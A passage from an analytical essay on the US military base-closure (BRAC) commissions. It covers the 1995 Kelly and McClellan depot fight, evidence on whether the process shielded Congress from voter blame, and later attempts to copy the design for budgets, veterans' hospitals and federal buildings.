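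Schwalbe's own regressions instead examine how House members voted on finished lists. His simple percentages show that in 1989, 37.5% of members with a major base on the list voted to reject it, compared with 9.1% of other members. The gap was similar in 1991 (41.7% versus 12.5%) and smaller in 1995 (38.1% versus 16.9%). Members of the Armed Services Committee voted much like other members.

His findings on party are unreliable. One of his tables for 1995 shows 28% of Republicans, the party opposing the President, voting to reject the list. Another shows that among members without a listed base, 27% of Democrats but only 8.7% of Republicans did so. The tables can't both be right, because too few Republicans had a listed base to make up the difference. He also calculates from the 1989 regression a 98% probability that a member with a listed base would vote to reject the list, although his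 own table shows that most such members voted to keep it.

Even a careful regression can miss political influence that enters before the Pentagon draws up its list. Suppose a member of the Appropriations Committee wins money for a new runway at a base in their district. The base then scores well on the condition of its facilities, so the Pentagon keeps it and proposes closing a similar base with an old runway. A researcher who compares only bases with equally good facilities will find that committee seats made no difference, because the member's influence is already part of the score. If the researcher left facilities out of the model, every well-kept base in a powerful member's district would count as evidence of politics, including those that the military had good reasons to maintain.

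Studies that examine only the commission's changes to the Secretary's list miss bases that the Department never proposed, out of caution or as a favor. Comparing closed bases with all the others would include these bases, but the researcher would still have to separate favors from military reasons for keeping them open.

A data set of closures also leaves out what happened after the vote. It counts McClellan Air Force Base in California as closed in 1995, the same as a base that the President had not tried to help.

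### Kelly and McClellan, 1995

The Air Force wanted to keep all five of its large repair depots, though all were working at less than half their capacity. In June 1995 the commission voted to shut the two that ranked as least efficient, at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio and McClellan Air Force Base near Sacramento, and to send their work to the other three, in Utah, Oklahoma and Georgia. McClellan would close entirely and Kelly would shrink. Neither base had been on the Pentagon's closure list. *Off Base* (Kitfield 1998), a report for Government Executive, calls the decision the largest reversal of the Pentagon's recommendations since the process began. The commission expected it to save $468 million a year.

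Closing McClellan in California would eliminate about 11,000 civilian jobs, and closing Kelly in Texas about 12,000, more than any other closures in the first four rounds. Both states looked likely to be close in the 1996 presidential election.

Government Executive reported that a senior Democrat wondered aloud why Georgia, House Speaker Newt Gingrich's home state, had escaped closures that year. Georgia's depot also stood to gain work. But the efficiency rankings explain the commission's choice without any favor to Gingrich, and the depots in Utah and Oklahoma gained too.

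President Clinton could save the two depots only by returning the whole list. The White House hinted that he might, and congressional leaders warned him not to. In early July the Defense Department found an alternative called "privatization in place", in which the Air Force would leave but private contractors would take over the buildings and most of the jobs. The Department had done the same on a smaller scale at Newark Air Force Base in Ohio after the 1993 round.

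Clinton called the commission's decision an "outrage" but approved the list on July 13, two days before his deadline. He argued that California and Texas had already suffered more than their share. The complaint was better founded for California, which had 22 closures over the four rounds by Hiebert's count, than for Texas, which had eight.

Clinton had followed the law's procedure, since he accepted every item and the Act did not then forbid privatization in place. But the commission's savings came from moving the work of five half-empty depots into three. If contractors kept the other two running, much of the surplus capacity would remain under private management.

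The all-or-nothing vote gave angry members no remedy, because rejecting the list in September would have kept both depots open under the Air Force, which was even further from what they wanted. The House voted to keep the list, and the dispute continued in other legislation.

#### The fight over the repair work

The main opponents were the Depot Caucus, more than 50 members with repair depots in their districts. Hansen, the future commissioner, was its House co-chairman, and the depot in his state, Utah, was one of the three due to gain. An existing law required a competition before the Air Force could move depot work worth more than $3 million to a private company, so the government depots could bid for the work that Clinton had promised to keep in Sacramento and San Antonio.

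In 1997 House members added a clause to the annual defense bill that would have barred private contractors from the two sites until the other depots were at least 80% busy. An attempt to remove it failed by 278 votes to 145. Senators from California and Texas threatened a filibuster, and the dispute held up the whole bill for weeks. The final version allowed the competitions to go ahead.

The Air Force then damaged its own case. It offered all the Sacramento work as a single contract, which suited large companies better than the government depots. For two months it refused to give the GAO information about the competition, although the GAO had a legal right to it. The GAO eventually told Congress that the Air Force did not have the analysis to justify a single contract. Kitfield also obtained an Air Force planning document from November 1997 that listed two assumptions: "Presidential promise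 will be kept" and "A private firm will win the competition".

In April 1998, a memo from the acting Air Force Secretary, Whitten Peters, was leaked. It described unusual White House interest in getting the defense company Lockheed Martin to bid and to do the work in California. Representative Norman Sisisky, a Democrat like the President, told Peters that the memo had "absolutely destroyed any chance" of more base-closure rounds.

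Lockheed Martin lost the bid to a team of Boeing and the Utah depot. Georgia's depot had already won the contract to maintain C-5 transport aircraft, work previously done in San Antonio. The San Antonio and McClellan depots had both closed by 2001, as the commission had ordered. For three years the White House had defended jobs that it could not guarantee, and workers at McClellan had seen the plans for their base change three times.

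#### What the dispute cost

The Senate voted against new rounds by 66 to 33 in 1997, 60 to 40 in 1999 and 63 to 35 in 2000. In September 2001, it voted for a new round by 53 to 47. Opponents had cited Clinton's intervention throughout, and Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that they could no longer do so under a new President.

The timing suggests that distrust of Clinton lost the process some votes, but it cannot have been the only obstacle. Forty-seven senators still voted no under Bush, and the House resisted until December. Members also doubted the Department's savings figures and feared closures in their own districts. By the late 1990s a budget surplus had weakened the case for cutting, and Defense Secretary William Cohen admitted that "all of the easy choices had been made". Members who opposed another round for any of these reasons could respectably cite Clinton's conduct in public.

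### Carrying out the list

When Congress authorized the 2005 round, it closed the loophole Clinton had used by barring privatization in place unless the commission itself recommended it and found it the cheapest option. Congress did not give the commission power to supervise closures, and the 2005 commissioners asked for the commission to last longer so that they could check that the Defense Department carried out their decisions.

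*The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*, an article in the Eastern Economic Journal, argues that the BRAC rules limited political influence over which bases closed, but that redevelopment gave interest groups reasons to lobby for favors. The commissions had no role in deciding who would get the land from closed bases.

Control over the list was the only one of the four kinds of independence that held from 1988 to 2005. No President or member of Congress removed a base from a finished list, even when 23,000 jobs in two important states were at stake. Appointments became more independent after 1988, though a President could still bypass the Senate and a chairman could still judge bases in his home state. The commissions never had independent data, only a better chance of catching errors in the Department's data. They had the least control over how the Department carried out the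 list, because each commission dissolved soon after reporting and the Department answered to the President.

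## Whether the design shifted the blame

A commission could take the blame for closing bases even if it was only partly independent. Senator Gramm hoped for this in 1985, when he imagined lying down in front of the bulldozers while his base closed anyway. The evidence that this happened is thinner than one would expect, given how many accounts of the BRAC rounds assume that members let bases close because voters held someone else responsible.

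### How members can escape blame

Kent Weaver set out the general theory in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions than about winning credit for popular ones. Their tactics include passing a decision to somebody else and limiting their own options so that they seem to have no choice.

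In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), Douglas Arnold argued that voters punish a member for a loss if they notice it, can trace it to a government decision, and can trace that decision to something the member did. He called this traceability. Everyone in a town notices when its base closes and knows that the government closed it, so a closure procedure can protect the local member only by hiding or removing their part in the decision.

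Strictly defined, blame shifting occurs when a procedure lowers the penalty voters impose on a member for a given loss. A small penalty alone does not show that this happened, because voters might have forgiven the member under any procedure.

Accounts of BRAC often fail to distinguish three ways the design could have lowered the penalty. The simplest is delegation, in which someone other than members of Congress chose the bases. Mayer notes in a Cato Institute article that members already gain from attacking agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service for carrying out laws that Congress passed. A commission gave them another body to attack.

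The design also made each loss look unavoidable. Once the President had approved a list, a member would probably have needed two-thirds of both chambers to save his base, and voters could hardly expect that of him. This protection from blame came from the President's veto and the rule that a list took effect unless Congress rejected it, so it would have worked even if the Pentagon had chosen the bases itself.

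Finally, a member could fight in public without changing the result. Vic Fazio, a Democrat from the Sacramento area, told the House in 1995 that his speech against the list was probably "a primal scream" and "a fruitless protest" (Congressional Record 1995). Mayer credits these words to Frank Tejeda of San Antonio, but Tejeda compared himself to a baseball team many runs behind in the last inning. Both men were defending depots that the commission had voted to close.

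Members did not always need to protest. Robert Matsui, also from Sacramento, told the House that he had voted to close two bases in his own district, which together employed 10,000 people, because he thought the earlier rounds were fair. His voters kept him in office. Joel Hefley of Colorado fought to save Lowry Air Force Base and an Army depot, then accepted the lists that closed them.

It is unclear how many affected members voted to reject the first round's list in 1989. David Hadwiger, a political scientist at Berkeley, counted 15 voting to reject it and nine voting to keep it. Schwalbe reported that 37.5% voted to reject it, which is nine out of 24, so one of the two probably reversed the numbers.

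### What happened at the next election

Before 1988 most people in Washington assumed that a member of Congress who lost a base would lose votes. Hadwiger (1991) tested this in *Pork and Votes*, using the November 1990 election. Of the 20 incumbents who had lost a base and faced a challenger, 19 won, which was about the normal rate.

The margins of members who had lost a base shrank slightly more than those of other members. Excluding first-term members, Hadwiger found an average fall of 5.25 points for the 18 who had lost a base and 3.76 points for the 234 who had not. Including first-term members, 79% of those who had lost a base won by less than in 1988, compared with 70% of the others. Only 19 members had lost a base, so the gap between those percentages amounts to about two people.

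Challengers rarely campaigned on closures. In Hadwiger's interviews with congressional staff, none described a challenger who had made a closure the main subject of a television or radio advertisement. One incumbent, Tom McMillen of Maryland, turned a closure to his advantage. He supported a law to convert much of Fort Meade into parkland and made this a central theme of his campaign. But no base on the list had closed by election day, so voters were reacting to an announcement while many of the jobs remained.

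In her Brazilian doctoral thesis, *O Processo Decisório em Torno do Fechamento e do Realinhamento de Bases*, Lima (2012) covered all five rounds. She followed House members whose districts lost more than 300 civilian jobs to a closure or realignment, and compared their results in the next general election with their results in the previous one and with results across the country.

| Election | Affected members on the ballot | Affected members who lost | Loss rate, affected | Loss rate, national | Change in vote share, affected | Change in vote share, national |
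|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 26 | 1 | 3.8% | 3.9% | −6.6 points | −3.4 points |
| 1992 | 28 | 3 | 10.7% | 10.8% | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| 1994 | 36 | 1 | 2.8% | 10.8% | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| 1996 | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 6.6% | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| 2006 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 6.1% | −2.5 | −2.2 |

Nine of the 165 affected members lost their seats, compared with about 13 if they had lost at the national rate in each election. Their vote share fell noticeably more than the national average only in 1990, and that gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 2.3 without members who ran unopposed. Bigger job losses did not consistently bring bigger penalties. Members whose districts lost more than 1,000 civilian jobs did worse than other affected members in 1990, but their average vote share barely changed in 1992 and rose in 1994.

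Lima concludes that the closures had no significant effect on elections and suggests that the BRAC laws shielded members of Congress from blame. Her figures support the conclusion about elections better than they support that explanation.

Her tests could easily have missed a moderate penalty. For the first round, they show an average fall of 4.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 1.6 points to a fall of 10.8. She also treats the same members before and after a round as two unrelated groups, which makes a real change harder to detect.

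Some of the damage may have occurred before the general election. Eighteen of the 188 affected members did not run again, and some may have retired because they expected to lose. Lima explains most of the departures after the 1988, 1991 and 2005 rounds, but not the 12 after the 1993 and 1995 rounds. She also leaves out four members who lost their party primaries in 1992, attributing their losses to new district boundaries and scandals. She may be right, but the closures could also have contributed.

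The larger gap is that she has no comparison with closures before 1988. To show that the commission shifted the blame, she would need evidence that voters had punished members more heavily when the Pentagon closed bases by itself. By her account, nobody had systematically tested the old assumption that they did.

### Other reasons voters might not punish

Voters may have forgiven members of Congress because the closures did less damage than feared. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures* (Hooker and Knetter, 1999) examined county-level data and found that local losses were small on average. If a town soon recovered, its member had little blame to shift.

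House members were also hard to defeat for any reason. Lima reports that between 85% and 98% of those who sought re-election from 1990 to 2010 won. Cox (2014) and a co-author argue that close competition for control of the House after 1994 led voters to judge members more by their party. A member would then lose fewer votes by going against his district's wishes, because voters would blame him for his party's actions anyway. That could explain the small penalties in 1996 and 2006 even if the commission had no effect.

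Some evidence suggests that protesting helped members avoid blame. Jennifer Duffy of the Cook Political Report, an election newsletter, told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that voters do not hold members responsible as long as they are seen fighting for the base or for a new use of the site. If she was right, the commission protected members who fought visibly, but not necessarily those who stayed quiet.

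Lima's results weakly point the same way. The 1988 commission worked mostly in secret, while later ones held public hearings, which she describes as a stage for members to show their opposition. The only election with a visible penalty followed the 1988 round. But members could still make speeches in Congress in 1989, and one election with 26 affected candidates is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. A better test would compare members who fought for their bases with those who accepted the loss. Hadwiger planned to examine this but had not done so in his 1991 paper.

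Campaigns suggest that voters think some closures can be avoided. In one of Senator Thad Cochran's re-election races, his fellow Mississippi Republican Trent Lott warned in an advertisement that without Cochran the state "could lose some of these important facilities". According to an article reproduced by the CSBA, a defense research group in Washington, incumbents and challengers across the country were promising to protect local bases. Members may still get credit for keeping a base off the closure list, even if they cannot save one already on it.

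Having outsiders make the decision does not always prevent a political reaction either. Krumins and Zhukov (2026) studied places where Moscow closed Soviet bases after it lost its hold on neighboring countries. Moscow made these decisions for geopolitical reasons, so local politicians had little to do with them. The closures still led to a lasting shift toward parties that opposed integration with the West or had ties to Russia. Losing a foreign army as an empire collapsed is very different from losing an American air base, but the result is a reason not to assume that voters forget a loss their own politicians did not choose.

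### Delegating an unpopular choice in the laboratory

Unlike the election studies, experiments can hold the loss constant and change only who makes the decision. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. One person could divide the money fairly, with five points for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and a second person and one each for the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second person. Afterwards, one of the two who stood to lose could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

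When the first person chose the unfair division himself, he received most of the punishment. When he delegated the choice and the second person chose the unfair division, the second person received most of it. Participants were also more willing to delegate when they could be punished. The first person had the same power and gained the same nine points in both cases, so the difference in punishment came from who made the final choice.

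This is good evidence that delegation alone can shift blame, even when everyone knows who delegated. It is weaker evidence of how much blame a member of Congress could avoid. The participants could punish the person who made the choice, but voters cannot remove a commissioner. They can only vote against their member, and they may do so because they cannot punish anyone else. The experiment also had no Congress that could reject the result and no representative who could protest against it. The person who delegated in the experiment stood to gain from the unfair choice, whereas a member who lost a base was among the losers.

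### The accountability objection

If BRAC did shift blame, some critics would object to it for that reason. The law professor David Schoenbrod argued in *Power without Responsibility* that Congress delegates so that it can claim credit for popular goals while agencies take the blame for the costs. Mayer reports that Schoenbrod objected only mildly to BRAC, noting that it let Congress shift the blame for unpopular decisions. Mayer was more troubled. He thought the results were good but disliked that "a largely unaccountable entity" had produced them.

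The objection rests on the widely accepted principle that voters should be able to reward or punish their representatives for decisions that affect them. But the kind of accountability BRAC weakened already served local voters much better than everyone else. Before 1988, a town could hold its member of Congress to account for its base, while taxpayers elsewhere had no obvious person to blame for the cost of keeping it open.

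Voters could also judge representatives by their votes to create the BRAC process, although critics assume that only a vote on the decision itself makes this possible. Members never voted on a particular base under BRAC, but they voted openly to create the process in 1988, 1990 and 2001. Those votes committed them to closing some bases, and voters could reasonably hold them responsible for that. Nor did the commission stop a political opponent from connecting the closures to a recorded vote on defense spending. In the 1995 debate, Randy Cunningham, a San Diego Republican, blamed the closures on California colleagues who had voted to cut $177 billion from defense and asked, "What did they expect?"

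Members could also avoid responsibility for the finished list, because bases could close by default without a vote in either chamber. This weakens the defenders' argument that Congress could have rejected the list. No senator had to take a position on the 2005 list in a recorded vote, although it closed bases in several states. When members did vote, they voted on the whole list, so constituents could not tell from the vote where a member stood on any one base.

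Members could also cite the process instead of defending the result. In the 2005 debate, according to the Congressional Record, Ray LaHood complained that colleagues were supporting a list they disagreed with "simply because this is the process that Congress established". Duncan Hunter, the Armed Services Committee chairman, urged members to let the list stand partly because the Department and the commission had both decided that some bases should close. Critics feared this behavior, though Hunter also defended the expected savings.

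The objection is therefore partly right, because voters could hold members responsible for deciding to close bases but not for choosing which ones. This loss is less serious when the choice is mostly technical. For example, a commission can compare two half-empty repair depots better than Congress can. But the 2005 round moved thousands of staff out of rented offices, which involved priorities that members should arguably have defended themselves.

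### How much blame shifting explains

Blame shifting could have helped BRAC by persuading members of Congress to authorize a round, or by stopping them from rejecting the finished list.

Shifting the blame was not needed to save the finished lists, which survived because most members had lost nothing, whatever voters in the affected districts thought. Lima counts 41 members with affected districts in 1995. Even if all of them had joined the 75 members who voted to reject the list, the total would have been at most 116, a little over half the votes needed for a House majority. The opposition was also concentrated in a few places, with California alone supplying 24 of the 75 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Last Attempt to Block Closure of Bases* (1995).

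The protection probably mattered more before members knew which bases would close, when many of them could fear a loss. One House vote on creating the 1988 commission was 223 to 186, much closer than the vote on the final bill. Hadwiger found that members whose districts the commission later hit hardest had supported it 12 to 10, almost exactly the same proportion as in the whole House. Either they could not foresee the closures or they did not expect them to be politically ruinous. No one yet had evidence of how voters would react to a commission's list.

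Cheney's failed 1990 proposal is the best evidence that members wanted more than someone to blame. The Democrats who controlled the House could easily have blamed a Republican Defense Secretary for base closures, but they distrusted the Pentagon, so they rejected his plan and accepted a commission.

Falling budgets helped, but they cannot explain that difference either. Mayer points out that defense spending had been shrinking since 1985 and unneeded bases were taking up a growing share of it. That pressure already existed when Armey's bill lost in 1987 and when Cheney's proposal failed in 1990. Congress also let the 2005 round go ahead while defense budgets were growing.

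The timing of the rounds also reduced the political damage to members of Congress. The commissions reported in years without congressional elections, or in 1988 just after one, so members always had at least a year between the vote on the list and the next general election. Spreading the closures over several rounds meant that fewer members were hurt at once. A government could use both methods without a commission.

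Agreement on the goal seems to have mattered more than blame shifting. Mayer writes that by the late 1980s most members of Congress accepted that some bases had to close, as long as they were in someone else's district. When Congress refused requests for new rounds from 2012 onward, budgets were tight again and members would have had the same people to blame, but many doubted the case for closures.

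## Attempts to copy the design for other decisions

In all five BRAC rounds, outsiders settled the list of bases, the list took effect by default, and Congress could not amend it. Reformers have borrowed these features for other problems, but rarely all at once, so the copies give some idea of which features matter. Mayer's Cato Institute article mentions proposals from the early 1990s for BRAC-like bodies to deal with Medicare, campaign finance, farm extension offices and Amtrak stations, among other things. None had achieved much by 1999.

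### Plans that Congress had to pass

People who want another commission often cite the one that helped rescue Social Security, the federal pension program, in 1983. Conversable Economist gives the usual account, in which the commission, headed by the economist Alan Greenspan, proposed changes that became the basis of a law. Mayer points out that the commission itself deadlocked. White House officials, congressional leaders and a few commissioners negotiated the settlement separately, and the commission then endorsed it.

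Congress did not treat the settlement as a fixed package either, and the House added a gradual rise in the retirement age from 65 to 67 by floor amendment. Both parties were willing to settle because the program would soon be unable to pay full benefits on time. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the reversion point was so bad that almost any plan was better.

Later commissions had no such deadline. One reported on Social Security, Medicare and similar benefit programs in 1995. Its chairman sought support for a nonbinding resolution containing its main ideas, but the Senate set the resolution aside by 63 votes to 36. A Medicare commission's 1999 proposals had to go through the normal legislative process and led to nothing substantial.

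The next big attempt was a task force on the federal deficit, proposed by Senators Kent Conrad, a Democrat, and Judd Gregg, a Republican. Sixteen of its 18 members would have been sitting members of Congress. Gregg said that BRAC had inspired it. Congress would have had to vote on the task force's plan without amending it, but the plan would have needed three-fifths of each chamber to pass. In January 2010 the proposal fell seven votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate.

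President Obama created a similar commission by executive order the next month. Twelve of its 18 members were legislators, and it could formally recommend a plan only if 14 members agreed. Gregg had said that a commission created this way would be "like a car without an engine". Its plan would not have taken effect by default, and because a President cannot order Congress to vote, there were only assurances from Democratic leaders that a vote would be held.

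In December 2010, 11 members supported a plan to cut deficits by about $4 trillion over a decade, three fewer than it needed. The threshold stopped the plan before Congress had to consider it, but Congress would probably have rejected it anyway. In March 2012, a few House members forced a vote on a budget modeled on the plan, and it lost by 382 to 38.

### Automatic cuts as a threat

Congress has also tried a default without a list. The Gramm-Rudman law of December 1985 came before the base commissions, so it was not a copy, but Senator Phil Gramm worked on both ideas. The law set deficit targets that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991. If Congress missed a target, spending was cut automatically, half from defense and half from other programs the law did not exempt.

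The formula cut spending without anyone choosing which programs deserved to lose money. The columnist George Will objected that a formula of this kind gave Amtrak subsidies the same social value as programs for babies with spina bifida. When members saw the cuts they had voted for, Mayer writes, they postponed the deficit targets, then left some programs out of the calculation, and then raised the targets. Congress replaced the system in 1990, and the 1991 deficit was $269 billion.

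A BRAC list hurt a minority of members badly and left the rest alone, so most members had no reason to overturn it. The Gramm-Rudman cuts would have hurt something in almost every district, which gave a majority a reason to change the rules.

In August 2011 Congress tried to use the same sort of cuts as a threat. It set up a joint committee of 12 of its own members, half from each party, to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If seven members agreed on a plan, both chambers had to vote on it by December 23, with no amendments and no filibuster. If Congress did not enact the savings, automatic cuts would make up the difference from 2013 to 2021, half of them from defense. The cuts were meant to be so crude that neither party would let them happen.

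On November 21 the committee's leaders announced that it had failed. The cuts began in March 2013 after a two-month delay, and Congress loosened the annual spending limits four times before they expired in 2021.

Romer and Rosenthal's theory suggests that a reversion point as bad as the automatic cuts should have helped the committee. But an Oregon school board wrote its own budget and put it to the voters, while the committee's Republicans and Democrats had to write a plan together, and each party could prefer the automatic cuts to the other's terms. Members could also expect to soften the cuts later because Congress had written the threat itself, and they did soften them.

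The committee's default also differed from BRAC's. If Congress did nothing in 2011, a formula that hardly anyone had wanted would take effect, rather than a plan worked out by a commission.

### The veterans' hospital commission

The closest copy of BRAC covered the hospitals and clinics of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which serves about nine million enrolled veterans. Most VA hospitals were built when treatment usually meant a hospital stay. A 2015 assessment found that over eight years, veterans' inpatient days had fallen by nearly 10%, while outpatient clinic workload had grown by more than 40%. Hatch (2021), in *Veterans Affairs Asset and Infrastructure Review Act*, reports that the VA had nearly 400 vacant buildings and a repair bill of more than $19 billion.

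The VA had already tried to reorganize its facilities without an all-or-nothing decision. In 2003 its officials proposed closing seven facilities and ending duplicate services at more than 30 others, while building two large facilities and 48 high-priority clinics. VA Secretary Anthony Principi appointed 16 outsiders to review the plan. They held 38 hearings and visited 81 sites. Principi announced the final decisions in May 2004.

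Principi, who later chaired the 2005 BRAC commission, told Congress in 2017 that some of the new hospitals and clinics recommended under this program, known as CARES, went ahead, while most of the proposals to change or close existing facilities failed. This happened because Congress did not have to accept or reject the recommendations as a package. He had reason to favor the BRAC method, but its supporters would have predicted this outcome.

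In 2018 Congress passed the Asset and Infrastructure Review Act, which copied BRAC almost step by step, from the published criteria to the 45 days Congress had to enact a resolution rejecting the whole list. The President would nominate the nine commissioners and the Senate would confirm them.

Even the resolution's one permitted sentence, printed in the House Manual, was the BRAC sentence with a different commission's name.

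Congress made some changes to the design. The list could include new buildings as well as closures, so a member could hope to gain something from it. At least three commissioners had to represent veterans' organizations. Moving work between sites was also harder for the VA than for the Defense Department, because the military can order its people to move and the VA cannot. Hatch notes that the VA had to estimate how many staff it would lose.

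The President was supposed to nominate the commissioners by May 31, 2021, but had named nobody by mid-December. The VA published its list in March 2022, before the Senate had confirmed anyone. Gordon, Early and Craven describe widespread protests against Secretary Denis McDonough's plans to close or shrink scores of facilities. Voters were complaining to members of Congress from both parties while the nominees awaited confirmation.

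On June 27, 2022, seven Democratic and five Republican senators, including Jon Tester, chairman of the committee that handled the nominations, announced that they would not let the process continue. Their statement, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee as *Tester, Manchin, Rounds, Colleagues Statement on Bipartisan Opposition*, said the recommendations would put both rural and urban veterans at a disadvantage. Mike Bost, the senior Republican on the House committee, accused the senators of refusing to do what the law required, according to Marine Corps Times' *VA's hospital closure commission won't move ahead* (2022).

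The senators said they would keep seeking money for VA buildings without a commission. Congress had been willing to accept roughly that half of the 2004 plan.

Once a President had forwarded the list, it would have been as hard to block as a BRAC list. Twelve senators were enough to stop the process earlier because there is no commission if the Senate does nothing about the nominees, whereas inaction in the rest of the design lets the closures go ahead. Senator Lott's hold in 2005 had exploited the same weakness. President Bush got around that hold with a recess appointment, but President Biden did not use one.

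The late nominations made this worse, because senators were deciding whether to create the commission when they already knew which hospitals were at risk. In a BRAC round, the President had to nominate the commissioners before the Secretary published his list. The commission never met, so nobody knows whether the default would have protected its list.

### Selling federal office buildings

Congress used a looser version of the design for civilian federal property. A 2016 law created the Public Buildings Reform Board, a small panel that recommends buildings for sale. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, approves or rejects the recommendations. If it approves them, it tells Congress, and the General Services Administration, which manages most federal offices, can sell the buildings without a special congressional vote on the list.

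The results have been modest. According to Bisnow, a real estate news service, the Board recommended 12 properties in 2020, and the government had sold ten of them for $193 million by 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rejected a list of 15 in 2021. On May 21, 2025, the Board submitted a list of 11 more, including the Department of Energy's headquarters, and OMB's *Letter to The Honorable Sam Graves* (2025) reported its approval two days later.

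The Public Buildings Reform Board's *Second Round Report* (2025) estimates that disposing of the 11 properties would save taxpayers $5.4 billion and bring in $346 million from sales. Bisnow reports that the Board put the one-time cost of preparing the buildings for sale at $459 million, more than the sales would raise. The gain therefore depends on the government no longer running and repairing the buildings.

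The Board could have proposed more buildings, but Facilities Dive reports that it limited the list to those whose selling costs could be covered by the proceeds of earlier sales. By contrast, Congress appropriated money in advance for the BRAC rounds after the first. GAO's *Federal Real Property*, published in September 2026, lists funding among the problems that have slowed the government's temporary process for disposing of property.

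An item can also drop off the list after OMB approves it. The 2025 list included the Wilbur J. Cohen building in Washington, which contains murals by Ben Shahn, Philip Guston and other painters. Congress had separately ordered its sale in an amendment to a water bill. In June 2026 a GSA official told the Board that the building shared heating and other systems with its neighbor, and that separating them would be "extremely expensive".

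The New Republic's *You'll Never Guess Who's Saving the Sistine Chapel of the New Deal* reports that GSA stopped offering the building for sale a month later. In September a House committee approved a bill to let the government keep it. A BRAC list would have bound the government to go ahead with the sale. The looser rules let officials correct what looks like a mistake, but they would also let someone with connections save a building that should be sold.

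Congress may have been able to leave itself out of these decisions because the sales threaten so few members. When an agency leaves a half-empty office in Washington, most of its staff can move to another office nearby, so no town loses its main employer.

### Two explanations and the record

*Running for Cover* (Brito 2010), a response to that year's deficit proposals, offers the most detailed argument about which parts of BRAC a copy needs. Jerry Brito, then at the Mercatus Center, thought BRAC worked because its commissioners were independent, its task was clear, and members of Congress had political cover. He gave the most credit to the default, which he called "silent approval", because it spared members from voting for any particular closure. The Conrad-Gregg bill, by contrast, would have made them approve every tax increase and spending cut on the record.

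Brito preferred a bill by Senator Sam Brownback for a commission to find wasteful federal programs, but it also lacked silent approval. He proposed adding silent approval and narrowing the commission's scope. He wrote that "a military base tends to have a fence around it", whereas it is hard to say where a federal program begins and ends. He would have excluded defense and benefit programs such as Social Security, leaving about 17% of the budget for the commission to review.

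Mayer puts more weight on the kind of decision, and thinks the model suits separate choices about one well-defined issue when people agree on the objective. A commission can compare two Air Force bases and say which is less cost-effective, but it has no similar way to weigh mass transit against college aid. He argues that Congress will hand over less power as the task gets broader.

The table compares the cases by the features central to these two arguments. Whether a choice was narrow and whether its aim was agreed on are matters of judgment.

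| Case | Outsiders chose the items | Default force | Vote without amendments | Narrow choice, agreed aim | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, 1983 | No, politicians negotiated | No | No | Agreed aim, broad choice | Became law, with amendments |
| Gramm-Rudman, 1985 | No, a formula | Yes, for the formula | No | No | Congress weakened it, then replaced it in 1990 |
| BRAC, 1988–2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, less clearly in 2005 | All five lists took effect |
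| CARES, 2004 | Yes, with the Secretary | No | No | Narrow choice, disputed aim | Some new buildings, few closures |
| Deficit commission, 2010 | Partly | No | No | No | 11 of the 14 votes needed |
| Joint committee, 2011 | No, legislators | Only for automatic cuts | Yes | No | No plan, so the cuts began |
| Buildings board, 2016 | Yes | Once OMB approves | No vote | Mostly | Some sales, one list rejected |
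| Veterans' commission, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow choice, disputed aim | Senators blocked the nominees |

The table supports Brito's argument less than one might expect. The Social Security plan passed without default force when doing nothing would have hurt nearly everyone, and Congress has approved trade agreements without it too. The veterans' commission had default force and failed anyway. The 2010 and 2011 bodies needed Congress to approve their plans, as Brito warned, but both collapsed before any such vote. He may still be right about why they collapsed, because legislators held two-thirds of the seats on the first and all the seats on the second, and they would have had to defend the plan to voters.

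The Department of Veterans Affairs' CARES process is the best evidence that BRAC's rules for Congress mattered. The government considered closures at individual hospitals, and outsiders reviewed them. CARES differed from BRAC mainly in lacking the two rules that made BRAC lists hard to pick apart, which were that a list took effect unless Congress rejected it and that Congress could not amend it. Because CARES lacked both, it cannot show which rule mattered more.

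Mayer's argument fits the budget cases well. Congress has refused to let a commission choose cuts across the whole budget that take effect unless Congress stops them. The nearest exception was Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board. A 2010 law let the board impose savings unless Congress replaced them, but no President appointed anyone to it, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

People often agree that spending should fall until they hear what would be cut. Brito cites a 1995 survey in which 79% of Americans approved of a balanced-budget amendment, but only 36% did when the question mentioned possible cuts to Social Security.

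Veterans' hospitals are harder for Mayer to explain, because they are separate sites and the 2018 law had wide support. *Speaker McCarthy* (Robyn 2023) adds a condition that helps. Dorothy Robyn, who had asked Congress for a new BRAC round in 2012, was responding to House Speaker Kevin McCarthy's proposal for a BRAC-like commission on federal spending. She argued that the players must agree that closures are good for the country as a whole, and that opposition to individual choices must come only from local interests, not from wider divisions in Congress.

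Closing veterans' hospitals raised a question Congress has long argued over, whether the VA should treat veterans itself or pay private doctors to do it. The Navy did not have to settle a comparable question to close a shipyard. Critics of CARES had feared that closures would force the VA to privatize some of its care. In 2018, members of Congress could agree to "modernize" the hospitals while disagreeing about what that meant.

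The late nominations explain the commission's failure at least as well as a lack of agreement on the aim does, and the process cannot be rerun with commissioners in place before the list came out. Lack of agreement seems a convincing explanation partly because the commission failed. If it had succeeded, someone could have cited the same 2018 law as proof that members agreed on the aim.

The table has other weaknesses as evidence. It contains only eight cases, and almost every pair differs in several features. Its five BRAC rounds count as one case, since the same Department closed the same kind of property under nearly the same law. It also leaves out bills that never passed, such as the two for a government waste commission that Riedl and Muccio (2006) supported in a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Congress may have turned down some designs that would have worked.

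Mother Jones' *Let's All Stop Talking About the Base-Closing Commissions* argues more bluntly that if something has only ever worked once, that mainly shows how hard it is to do. This is a fair warning to anyone who treats BRAC as a general method, but nobody has tested a complete copy, since the veterans' process ended before its commission existed.

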